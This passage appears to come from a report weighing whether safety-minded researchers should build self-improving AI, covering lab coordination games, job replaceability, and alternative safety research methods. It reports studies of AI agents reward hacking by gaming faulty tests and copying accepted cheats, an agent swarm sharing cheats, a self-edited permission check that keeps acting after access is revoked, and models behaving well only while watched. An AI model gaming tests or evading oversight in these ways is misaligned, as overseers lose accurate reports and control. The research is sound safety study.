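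Conitzer illustrates the two stable outcomes with a story. You and a neighbour rent the two halves of a house, and you both like candles. The builders cut corners, so the house may be extremely flammable, in which case one candle in either half will burn it all down. You would never light a candle if you lived there alone. But if your neighbour always lights them, going without won't save your belongings, so you may as well enjoy candles too. Your neighbour reasons the same way, so you both light candles every evening.

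Conitzer suggests that people could drift into this situation if they had always lit tiny, safe candles and then one day could buy only large ones. AI companies may have drifted in a similar way, by keeping their habit of pushing ahead when they moved from weaker systems to self-improving ones. Conitzer thinks people should be able to coordinate on the safer choice, and notes that defining a red line could create a clear moment of decision. Amodei's speed limit would be one way to do this.

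The size of $r$ is the hardest to settle. At a safety event in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. Some members wanted better cybersecurity first, while others wanted assurance that the resulting AI would not send probes across the universe. Conitzer concluded that the members were picturing quite different futures.

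Laboratories may disagree just as widely. Suppose the harms aren't additive and one laboratory believes that $r$ is $\tfrac14$ while its rival believes it is $\tfrac32$. The first will start regardless, and the second, knowing this, will start too, so the more optimistic laboratory in effect decides for both. Convincing evidence of danger could change this outcome by changing the first laboratory's estimate.

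The game also leaves out Clune's main reason for joining. It fixes $r$ in advance, but Clune and Amodei believe that careful builders can reduce it. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". If that is right, a safety researcher might reduce the harm by joining a laboratory that has already started and improving its precautions, though the laboratory might otherwise have hired somebody just as careful. Starting a new laboratory is harder to defend on these grounds, because it adds another source of risk and makes the existing laboratory safer only if that laboratory copies its precautions.

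Expecting others to start can also help to make them start. Suppose again that the harms don't add up and $r$ is above 1, and that you think your rival will start with probability $p$. Starting gets you $1-r$ either way, while abstaining gets you $-pr$ on average. Starting is better when

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{r}.$$

With $r$ at $\tfrac32$, a laboratory has reason to start if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do so. With $r$ at 10, it needs to be more than 90% sure. When a respected builder calls the technology inevitable, every laboratory has a reason to raise its estimate of $p$, and some may pass the threshold and start. The July letter may have had the opposite effect, since each company learned from it that many people inside its rivals would rather slow down.

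## If one researcher declines, does someone else do the same work?

In Conitzer's game, a laboratory decides whether to start when its rival may start anyway. An engineer with a job offer from a company like Recursive faces a smaller version of this choice, because the company may hire somebody else if they decline. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person declined it. The more replaceable the engineer is, the smaller their counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would happen if they declined.

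The idea comes from the ethics of career choice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. Such jobs are competitive, so if she declined, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine. Sophie's counterfactual impact is therefore one life a week. If she instead took a lucrative job and donated two-thirds of her salary, nearly all the good her donations did would not have happened otherwise, because whoever else got the job would probably have kept the money.

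MacAskill then applies this reasoning to harmful jobs. Suppose Sophie's best-paid option is to work as an engineer for a petrochemical company. The company would probably emit as much carbon dioxide without her, and since she cares about the climate, she might even find ways to reduce its emissions. Nobody is worse off if she takes the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. A safety-minded engineer could make the same argument for building self-improving AI, with safety work in place of the donations.

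### Why replacement is rarely complete

In its early days, 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded, sometimes taught a simple version of the argument that someone else would do the same work anyway, and used it as a partial defence of harmful jobs. It apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The argument shows that people's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. Even if their true impact is half as large, people in very harmful jobs still do a lot of harm.

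Replacement may be incomplete for several reasons. The employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary. Its first choice is probably better at the job than the runner-up. And a runner-up who isn't hired takes another job and displaces someone there, who displaces someone else in turn, so a full analysis has to follow the whole chain. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this last complication the Iteration Effect.

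In AI, the effect of taking a job depends heavily on what the runner-up does instead. Suppose you accept the job at Recursive and the runner-up joins a frontier laboratory that was short of engineers. The runner-up displaces nobody there, so one more person is building self-improving AI than if you had become a teacher, even though Recursive could have replaced you.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) suggests this is a realistic worry, since high salaries and fast hiring are signs that these companies are short of talent. It considers the replaceability argument fairly weak. It adds that if the work is harmful, doing it better than the next candidate would makes things worse. It recommends some safety jobs at these companies, but advises against jobs that mainly make models more powerful unless the applicant greatly trusts the company. A safety-minded builder's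 job may fall into both groups.

80,000 Hours also thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in the decision. An applicant can still learn something about it by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, as the 2015 article suggests.

### Replaceable as an engineer, irreplaceable as an influence

For building to do little harm and much good, a safety-minded researcher should be easy to replace as a contributor to capability but hard to replace as an influence on safety. Clune relies on both ideas, since he treats self-improving AI as inevitable but also wants "the best and brightest minds" to work on it, especially people who care about safety.

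A person can be replaceable in a job but not in how they use the money from it. Sophie, for instance, is an ordinary engineer but an unusual donor. MacAskill's best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Another owner would have produced munitions more efficiently without saving anyone.

In both cases, the harm and most of the good come from different activities, whereas a builder's harm and good often come from the same one. Other builders listen to a researcher whose methods make their systems more capable, and they would have less reason to listen if anyone could have invented those methods. This overlap is smaller for someone who guards the scoring programs or tests new agents, because that work adds less to capability, but it is also closer to auditing or testing than to building.

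Recursive's investors don't seem to think its founders are easy to replace. GV writes that companies which define their categories are "human capital companies at their core". The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) reports that investors valued Recursive at $4.65 billion when it had no released product and fewer than 30 employees, which is more than $155 million per employee.

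An ordinary engineer may still have unusual influence. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people at frontier AI companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives the example of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and got clarifications and commitments in response. But its other examples are people who had left OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon likewise left Anthropic to be heard. Their influence came from having worked at a powerful company, and people can work at one without building open-ended systems.

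A new employee also can't assume that their influence will outweigh the rest of their work. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that he expects a new employee, by default, to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing. If the institution does more harm than good, the employee needs a specific reason to think their own work will do more good than harm.

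### A worked example

The earlier model of capabilities spillover, in which work brings dangerous systems forward by $a$ and adequate safety forward by $b$, also works for a single job. Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ be your own effects in days, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ those of the person who would replace you. If the chance that somebody fills the job without you is $p$, then taking it shortens the dangerous period by

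$$\Delta = (b_1-a_1)-p(b_2-a_2).$$

A negative result means that the period gets longer. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone else would fill the job ($p = 0.9$). You would bring dangerous systems forward by 10 days and adequate safety forward by 6, so before counting the replacement, your work makes the dangerous period 4 days longer. The table shows the effect of taking the job, depending on how much the replacement would do for safety. In the middle column, the replacement brings dangerous systems forward by 10 days, as you would. In the last column, the replacement is less skilled and brings them forward by only 8.

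| Days by which the replacement brings safety forward | Effect of taking the job, equally skilled replacement | Effect of taking the job, less skilled replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 days shorter | 3.2 days shorter |
| 2 | 3.2 days shorter | 1.4 days shorter |
| 4 | 1.4 days shorter | 0.4 days longer |
| 6 | 0.4 days longer | 2.2 days longer |

With an equally skilled replacement, the net effect of taking the job changes sign at about 5.6 days, so you do some good even if the replacement is only a little less careful than you. With the less skilled replacement, it changes sign at about 3.6 days, so taking the job is harder to justify if you are the better engineer.

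These figures ignore what the person you displace does next. Suppose that half the time they would do the same work at another company, in a job that would otherwise have stayed empty. If they are as skilled as you but do nothing for safety, the benefit of your taking the job falls from 5 days to half a day. If they would bring safety forward by 2 days, a benefit of 3.2 days becomes a harm of 0.4 days.

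The example also suggests that joining a company that attracts careful people achieves little, because the runner-up for the job is probably careful too. You could improve most on your replacement at a company whose other applicants don't care about safety, but that may also be the company where it is hardest to get safety work done.

Now suppose the field is small and a few people originate most of the ideas. If you decline, the probability $p$ that someone else has the same ideas soon enough to matter is only 0.2. With the other numbers unchanged and an equally skilled replacement, taking the job lengthens the dangerous period by 2 days if the replacement would do nothing for safety, and by 3.2 days if they would do as much as you. Whenever $p$ is below 0.4, taking this job lengthens the dangerous period even if the replacement would be completely careless.

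Being hard to replace is an advantage if your work does more good than harm. Suppose you or your replacement would bring safety forward by 12 days instead of 6. Taking the job then shortens the dangerous period by 1.6 days in the small field but only 0.2 days in the crowded one. Researchers who come up with new ideas therefore have to make sure that their work helps on balance, because they can't count on someone else doing the same work if they decline. Their ideas may also have much larger effects than an ordinary engineer's work, which would multiply all these figures.

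### From a few scientists to a funded industry

In 2019, Clune estimated that tens of thousands of researchers were working on the manual route to AI, but "very few scientists" on AI-generating algorithms. He knew of no work that tried to combine all three of his pillars. He presented the small number of researchers as an attraction, partly because it reduced the risk that another team would publish the same idea first. But it also means that a researcher who declines the work is unlikely to be replaced soon.

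The small field in the example therefore fits 2019 better. Even if society was bound to follow this path eventually, someone else might not have written the next paper, so a safety-minded researcher who entered the field in 2019 couldn't reasonably assume that the same work would happen without them.

The harm may still have been small, because many of these ideas had limited use until computing power and language models improved. If an idea is published five years before anyone can make much use of it, and somebody else would have thought of it in that time, early publication barely brings dangerous systems forward. But this defence gets weaker as the technology improves, because new ideas can be put to use sooner.

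Chen and colleagues' survey suggested that the field was much larger by 2026, and companies had plenty of money to hire. Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* announces a deal for computing infrastructure, on top of the money Recursive had raised from investors. For most engineering jobs, the crowded field is now the better comparison. AI agents can also do much of the programming, so a company that fails to hire one engineer may not need to find another.

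Original ideas still seem to come from relatively few people. Clune co-wrote many of the best-known papers, from POET to Hyperagents. Recursive began with eight founders, according to GV. If all eight had declined, frontier laboratories would still have automated their research, but they might have put much less effort into open-ended search. The claim that somebody else would do the work is therefore more convincing for an engineer who joins Recursive now than for its founders.

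### Is a replaceable builder still responsible?

Many people think that "someone else would have done it" is no excuse. Glover's 1975 paper, cited here in its 2003 Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if they don't. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* points out that almost anyone who took part in the atrocities of a repressive regime could have said the same. 80,000 Hours gives the example of shooting someone whom a hitman is about to shoot anyway, which would still be wrong.

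Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that an action isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. But this excuses fewer actions than it may seem to. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a course summary of Glover's paper, describes a case in which a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits empty every plate. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for as much harm as if he had stolen one villager's whole lunch.

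A similar illusion can affect AI researchers, because a tiny share of an enormous harm can still be large. 80,000 Hours quotes an adviser who argued that about 6,000 authors attended a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, so one more person working on capabilities adds only 1/6,000. The adviser also made the fair point that the same person's later contribution to the much smaller field of AI safety would probably matter more. But if a year of the field's work raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, one researcher's equal share would be more than 13,000 expected deaths.

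MacAskill's defence of harmful jobs depends on whether anybody ends up worse off. He contrasts the petrochemical engineer with a trader whose wheat speculation hurts poor people. The trader's replacement would have made different trades and hurt different people, so some victims are worse off because of the trader. An AI catastrophe would probably harm mostly the same people no matter who built the system, so the builder is more like the engineer. If those people knew the odds, they would want a careful engineer to take the job in the crowded field when the alternative was a careless one, but to stay away from the job in the small field.

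80,000 Hours' later article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which MacAskill co-wrote, is much more cautious. It advises against seriously harmful jobs in the vast majority of cases, even when the good seems to outweigh the harm, partly because people overestimate the good. It says they should be especially wary when they stand to gain money or status. The article suggests that a harmful job may be justified if its benefits are about 100 times larger than the harm, or perhaps only two to five times larger if the harm is a side effect.

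Whether the builder in the crowded field meets even the lower standard depends on what counts as their harm. If the replacement is equally skilled and does nothing for safety, taking the job brings dangerous systems forward by only 1 extra day on average, because the replacement would probably have caused most of the 10-day speedup anyway. The 6 days of safety progress are then six times the harm. But if builders are responsible for everything they do themselves, the harm is 10 days, which is more than the benefit. The article also treats lack of consent as a reason to decline when the benefits are less than 100 times the harm, and nobody has asked the public to consent to the risk.

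The hitman example suggests that people can't always discount the harm they do because a replacement would have done it too. This is a serious objection to builders who think their work makes the world more dangerous but excuse it because someone else would do the same. It is a much weaker objection to people whose work makes AI safer on balance, since they don't need the excuse.

### When many people reason alike

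Someone is less likely to replace you if the possible replacements share your worries. Suppose you and five other people could do a job, and each of the others would accept an offer with a probability of about 37%. If you decline, there is a 90% chance that at least one of them will accept. But if three of the five share your worries and also decline, the chance that one of the remaining two will accept is about 60%. Refusing together therefore makes a large difference, even though each of you might think your own refusal matters little.

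In this example, it is still worse for the careful people to refuse together than for one of them to take the job. With the earlier numbers, a careful builder makes the dangerous period 4 days longer, while a 60% chance of an equally skilled builder who does nothing for safety makes it 6 days longer on average. If all six people refused, the job would stay empty and the period wouldn't get longer. The value of refusing therefore depends on how many of the possible replacements can be persuaded to refuse too.

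Carlsmith makes a similar point about laboratories. Some decision theories advise people to act as they would want everyone who reasons like them to act. He argues that this doesn't mean Anthropic should leave the AI race, because some of its rivals intend to carry on whatever anyone else does, so its choice isn't linked to theirs in the way these theories require. But this argument works less well for researchers who do reason alike. If a thousand safety-minded people each become builders because they think someone else would otherwise take the job, and many of those they displace find similar work elsewhere, the field may grow by hundreds of people even though none of them thought they were adding to it.

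Joining can also make it more acceptable for other people to take the same sort of job, including people who will do nothing for safety. Refusing can likewise encourage others to refuse. Glover describes how a political party that is losing support can lose even more, since people see little point in voting for a party that never wins. In the same way, careful employees might leave a company as their allies leave, until nobody there objects to dangerous work.

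Carlsmith worries that Anthropic may already employ too much of the AI safety community's talent, although he joined it. The first careful engineer at a company may be the only person who asks whether an agent can edit its own tests, but at a company with forty such engineers, someone else would probably ask if one of them didn't.

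## How much can be learned without building the risky kind of system?

A safety researcher who turns down a job building self-improving AI can still study it. They could experiment on small systems, test groups of existing models, inspect a laboratory's systems as an outside evaluator, or work on theory and the history of evolution. If researchers can use these methods to learn what builders learn, then the strong version of the argument, that only builders can foresee how open-ended systems will fail, is false.

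### Small systems built for study

Running a small open-ended system still counts as building one, but the system isn't dangerous. Ecoffet and colleagues recommended this kind of work in 2020 and proposed several experiments on "low-stakes but representative systems" to find out how far people can control an open-ended search.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether a search can avoid forbidden results. It would use MAP-Elites, the algorithm behind Rainbow Teaming, which sorts what it finds into kinds, or niches. The algorithm would be given one list of niches to fill and another to stay out of. It would pass if it found excellent solutions for every wanted niche without ever finding a good one for a forbidden niche. For example, a program that evolves pictures might have to produce convincing cats and boats but never a convincing gun. This is hard because a stepping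 stone on the easiest route to a good boat might look like a gun, and the program can't classify a picture until it has drawn it. In an easier version, a search would look for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

Unfortunately, there seems to be no published test of this idea, though one would be safe and need few resources. Rainbow Teaming also fills a grid of niches, but it is designed to find the harmful ones. *OMNI* cites the 2020 paper and still calls the safe use of open-ended algorithms an open research question. Clune and Lehman co-wrote both papers, so even people who had thought about the problem for years had no answer in 2023.

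Another proposal was to train a controller, a program that receives an exact statement of what the designer wants and chooses the incentives for the search. In an artificial world, for example, it might decide which creatures breed. If the controller learned to produce the wanted creatures, researchers would know that such a search can be steered. They still wouldn't know how to state exactly what they want, as Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge. Training would also take many complete runs, so the method suits searches that are quick and need little computing power.

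Biologists have carried out the remaining proposal, to copy a search partway through and see how far the copies diverge. They call this a replay experiment, after Stephen Jay Gould's thought experiment of replaying the tape of life. In one case, they froze samples of an *E. coli* population as it evolved the ability to feed on citrate, then revived them. Later samples were more likely than earlier ones to evolve the ability again, apparently because they carried mutations that made it easier to evolve.

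In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) did the same with software. They evolved 1,000 populations of small programs for 200 generations on the task of labeling a whole number as small, large or neither. Only three populations solved it, and 529 got stuck at a score of 75%. For each of the three successes, Ferguson and Lalejini went back to every generation before the solution appeared, made 100 copies of the population, and let each copy continue with different random choices. This took roughly 37,000 extra runs.

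In one population, the best score rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but the chance of eventually solving the task hardly changed. At generation 39, that chance jumped from 1% to 40% while the best score stayed the same. The 40% figure comes from 100 copies, so its random error is about 10 points either way, which is too small to explain the jump. In another population, the chance rose from 5% to 62% as the best score rose by one point. In the third, the chance sometimes fell substantially as evolution continued.

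This is worrying if the outcome is deception instead of a solved puzzle. Someone watching only the scores would have seen nothing at generation 39, when the outcome became 40 times as likely. A replay experiment would have revealed the change, but only to someone who knew which outcome to look for and had seen it happen at least once. If no run has ever produced the outcome, all the copies fail and there is nothing to compare. Ferguson and Lalejini also point out that nobody yet knows whether lessons from one population apply to others.

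Chance only partly determines how digital organisms evolve. In *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017), many different self-copying programs could have founded a population, but three of them, or their close relatives, became the common ancestor in most populations. Which program founded a population then strongly influenced what evolved later.

Newer work comes closer to self-improving AI. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, 2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check permissions, and copied the runs at shared starting points to compare different rules. Suppose a program checks before every action whether it has permission. An editor reduces the number of checks by having the program remember the answer until the version number on its access token changes. The edited program passes every test. Later, the service starts to allow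 delegated permission, which somebody higher up can withdraw without changing that number. The edited program now keeps acting after it loses permission, while the original still works correctly.

The team then used archive code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar open-source system. In 22 of 48 runs, the search kept using an unsafe program because of its old high score, even though the archive contained a correct program every time. When the team rescored the archive with up-to-date tests, all 22 failures disappeared from the main tests, but new combinations of events still exposed unsafe behaviour in three runs.

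Zhang and colleagues also started from 42 programs that had already failed. After six more rounds, 14 were still unsafe when the editor worked on the failed program, but only one was when it went back to the original. The search also remained useful with careful checking. In a larger experiment, programs that passed full tests cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests.

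These are specific lessons about how to run an archive, and the team learned them without building a powerful agent. But the tasks were narrow, the models doing the editing never changed, and the tests were correct by design. A real self-improving system might change the model that does its editing, and its tests might be wrong.

Copying runs also gets expensive as systems become more realistic. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², Weco AI's system for rewriting an agent that does AI research. In eight days, it kept seven of the 99 rewrites it tried. To test whether an improved agent was better at making further improvements, the team did three runs with the improved agent in charge and three with a human-designed agent, all from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The team considered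 this inconclusive and said settling it would cost too much. Three copies are very few next to Ferguson and Lalejini's 100 per generation, but many studies have fewer. In Chen and colleagues' hand-coded sample, only 14% of studies of recursive self-improvement had independently tested two or more reruns.

### Groups of existing models

Researchers can also put existing models together and watch how they affect one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 such experiments, with about 20,000 agents and six commercial models. Vaid wrote down the design and predictions of each one before running it.

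Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code in the record, 59 of the 172 agents that saw it (34%) still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the cheat had been accepted than afterwards. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was labeled "accepted".

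Vaid also traced how the first cheats arose. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. The cause was one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents who read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents who didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68. A designer could easily write such a sentence without thinking about its effect.

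Some results were less alarming. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one, but this depended heavily on the problem, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the headline figures mostly reflect that model's behaviour.

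Vaid did more than a tester usually does by designing the record, the labels and the networks, but is still closer to a tester than a builder, because the groups of agents weren't open-ended. The agents worked on fixed problems for a few rounds and then stopped, and they didn't invent tasks or improve themselves. The study is also almost no help to other people in making more capable agents.

The experiment is still useful to builders because its shared record resembles an archive, where agents see earlier work and the verdict on it. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. The evidence for the second idea is modest. When the record also showed that auditors had later overturned the verdict, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

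Vaid couldn't find out whether cheating lasts when agents learn from the record. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem (70% versus 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the effect disappeared (39% versus 32%). The effect might return if the accepted cheats became training data, but a researcher would have to build a system that learns from its own output to find out.

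### Evaluators with access to a laboratory

Outside evaluators can study the systems that matter most without building another one. They could also run experiments that small teams can't afford. With enough access, an evaluator could make two copies of a saved version of a laboratory's system, let one keep improving by the old method and the other by the new one, and compare how safe they became. Pu and colleagues recommend paired runs like these, with equal budgets. They found that existing studies of reused improvement methods focus more on capability gains than on whether safety rules survive.

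Gong and colleagues explain that evaluators can identify accumulating harm only by examining a model's intermediate versions. To show that a flaw was inherited, they also have to trace where each change came from and test the descendants separately. Evaluators could do neither if a company gave them only its latest model.

A recent incident shows how useful it would be for evaluators to have access to the original agents and environment. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared ways of cheating on a message board. It is unclear how much the board contributed to the cheating. Agents probably wouldn't have found it unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so it may have done more to encourage those agents than to corrupt honest ones. In Vaid's study, by contrast, most agents were honest until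 they saw somebody else cheat. An evaluator with access could rerun the swarm with and without the board and compare how much the agents cheated.

Secrecy is the main weakness of this method. Anthropic's redactions, for example, make even METR's careful estimates hard for others to check. Other laboratories can't learn from mistakes they never hear about, and a second evaluator can't correct the first. Access is also usually voluntary, so a company with something to hide can refuse it or withhold damaging information.

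But some secrecy is good for safety. If evaluators published every detail of how a laboratory speeds up its research, its competitors could copy the methods. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest computer security as a possible model, since researchers there try to disclose vulnerabilities responsibly. For self-improving AI, evaluators might publish how an agent cheated, how often, and what stopped it, while leaving out how the agent became so capable. Such a report would help other laboratories make their systems safer more than it would help them speed up their research.

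Even an outside evaluator whom the company treats well arrives after it has made most of its design choices. The evaluator can recommend a different way of choosing parents for new agents, for example, but someone at the company has to agree to it.

### Theory, breeding and human invention

Theory can reveal dangers that people might not think to test for. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a self-improving system's true performance can fall even if it never changes its goals, as long as it keeps choosing changes by a measure that differs from what people want. Checking that the system's goals were intact would not reveal this problem.

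Chen and colleagues cite real cases of a similar gap. In one, a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never managed the task they were for. Researchers can't work out from theory how often or how soon this will happen in a particular system, so they have to measure it.

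Natural evolution is the only open-ended process known to have produced general intelligence, so it is an obvious thing to study. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest asking how human morality evolved and whether something like it was bound to appear, since the answer might indicate whether an evolved AI would care about people. But evolution has happened only once, which makes it hard to estimate how likely morality was to evolve. Australia's isolated wildlife and the similar adaptations of unrelated species partly show what happens when evolution runs again, but Ecoffet and colleagues found no simple conclusion in them.

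Breeding provides more examples. People turned wolves into dogs, which is encouraging, but an attempt to breed bees that make more honey led to "killer bees". AI researchers may also have a harder task than breeders, because a capable AI agent, unlike a wolf, might work out what its testers want and behave well only while they watch.

Science and technology are open-ended too, and people have long tried to direct them. The history of biodefence is probably more relevant than that of breeding, because biodefence researchers have had to decide which experiments are responsible and how much to tell the public. That history can help people design rules for laboratories, but it is less likely to help them predict what an algorithm will do. Ecoffet and colleagues themselves doubt how well lessons from human innovation apply to computer searches.

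### Do small systems mislead?

The main objection to this caution is that the dangerous behaviour may appear only in large systems. Clune gave a reason to expect this in 2019, when he argued that an amount of computation that had never produced much of interest might suddenly be enough once somebody combined the right parts. He wrote that the science-fiction story of a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to bed and wakes to find they have created sentient life is "far more conceivable" for an AI-generating algorithm than for AI assembled by hand.

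Some evidence from language models supports the worry. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Across 13 models, larger ones were affected more, with a correlation of 0.67. The smallest were hardly affected, so someone who tested only those would have concluded there was no problem. The correlation depends mostly on a few models with more than 200 billion parameters, and one mid-sized model went against the trend.

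Reward hacking can have a threshold too. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked its reward 8% of the time, while three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion did so at least 48% of the time.

Other studies found the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some. *EvilGenie* (2025) also reports less reward hacking among models that solved more problems, but warns that the cheating may have moved to harder tasks. A review, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), draws no general conclusion about size from such comparisons, because the studies gave models different opportunities to cheat. It cites two related DeepSeek models with reward hacking rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. The second had received more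 reinforcement learning, so training may matter as much as size.

None of these studies followed a small self-improving system as it grew into a large one, and direct evidence about whether such systems become less safe is mixed. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after training on data it had generated itself. In AIDE², reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% over the run, although nobody had selected for this. The number of cases fell from about 21 to 12 out of 38, so the drop may partly be luck, and Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused it. Someone who had measured only the first version of either system would have predicted the last one badly.

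Small systems therefore seem to be a fair guide to the kinds of failure to expect and a poor guide to how common they will be. They are particularly poor for rare failures. If a failure happens in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent runs is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Ferguson and Lalejini's rare solution appeared in 0.3% of runs. If they had done 100 runs instead of 1,000, they would have had a 74% chance of never seeing it. A team that can run a large system only three times will miss most outcomes this rare, whether or not its members care about safety.

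The objection supports building less than it first seems to, because even if only large systems show the worst failures, frontier laboratories already have large systems that evaluators can study. If nobody had yet built a large self-improving system, researchers would have to build one to observe its failures directly. Clune's sudden jump would then be a reason to hold back, because researchers would create the danger by running the experiment that revealed it.

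| Method | What it reveals | What it can miss | Capabilities spillover | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small systems built for study | How particular design choices lead to failure, and how much depends on chance | Rare failures, and those that need scale | Low if the tasks are narrow | Published code and modest computing power |
| Groups of existing models | How bad behaviour spreads between agents | What happens when agents learn from one another permanently | Very low | Paid access to models |
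| Outside evaluators | How the most advanced systems behave | Whatever the company withholds | Low if they publish failures but not methods | The company's permission, or a law |
| Theory, evolution and human invention | Which kinds of failure are possible | How often and when they will happen | Usually very low | A library |
| Building a powerful system | How that system behaves, from the first design onwards | Rare failures, if runs are expensive | High | A laboratory's money and computers |

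The methods are more useful together. Zhang and colleagues found in a small system that old scores can keep an unsafe program in use. An evaluator could ask a laboratory whether it rescores its archive when the tests change, and check the answer in an afternoon. This works well for failures that somebody has already thought of. People who work on a system every day have an advantage in finding other failures, because they may notice something odd that no evaluator would know to ask about.
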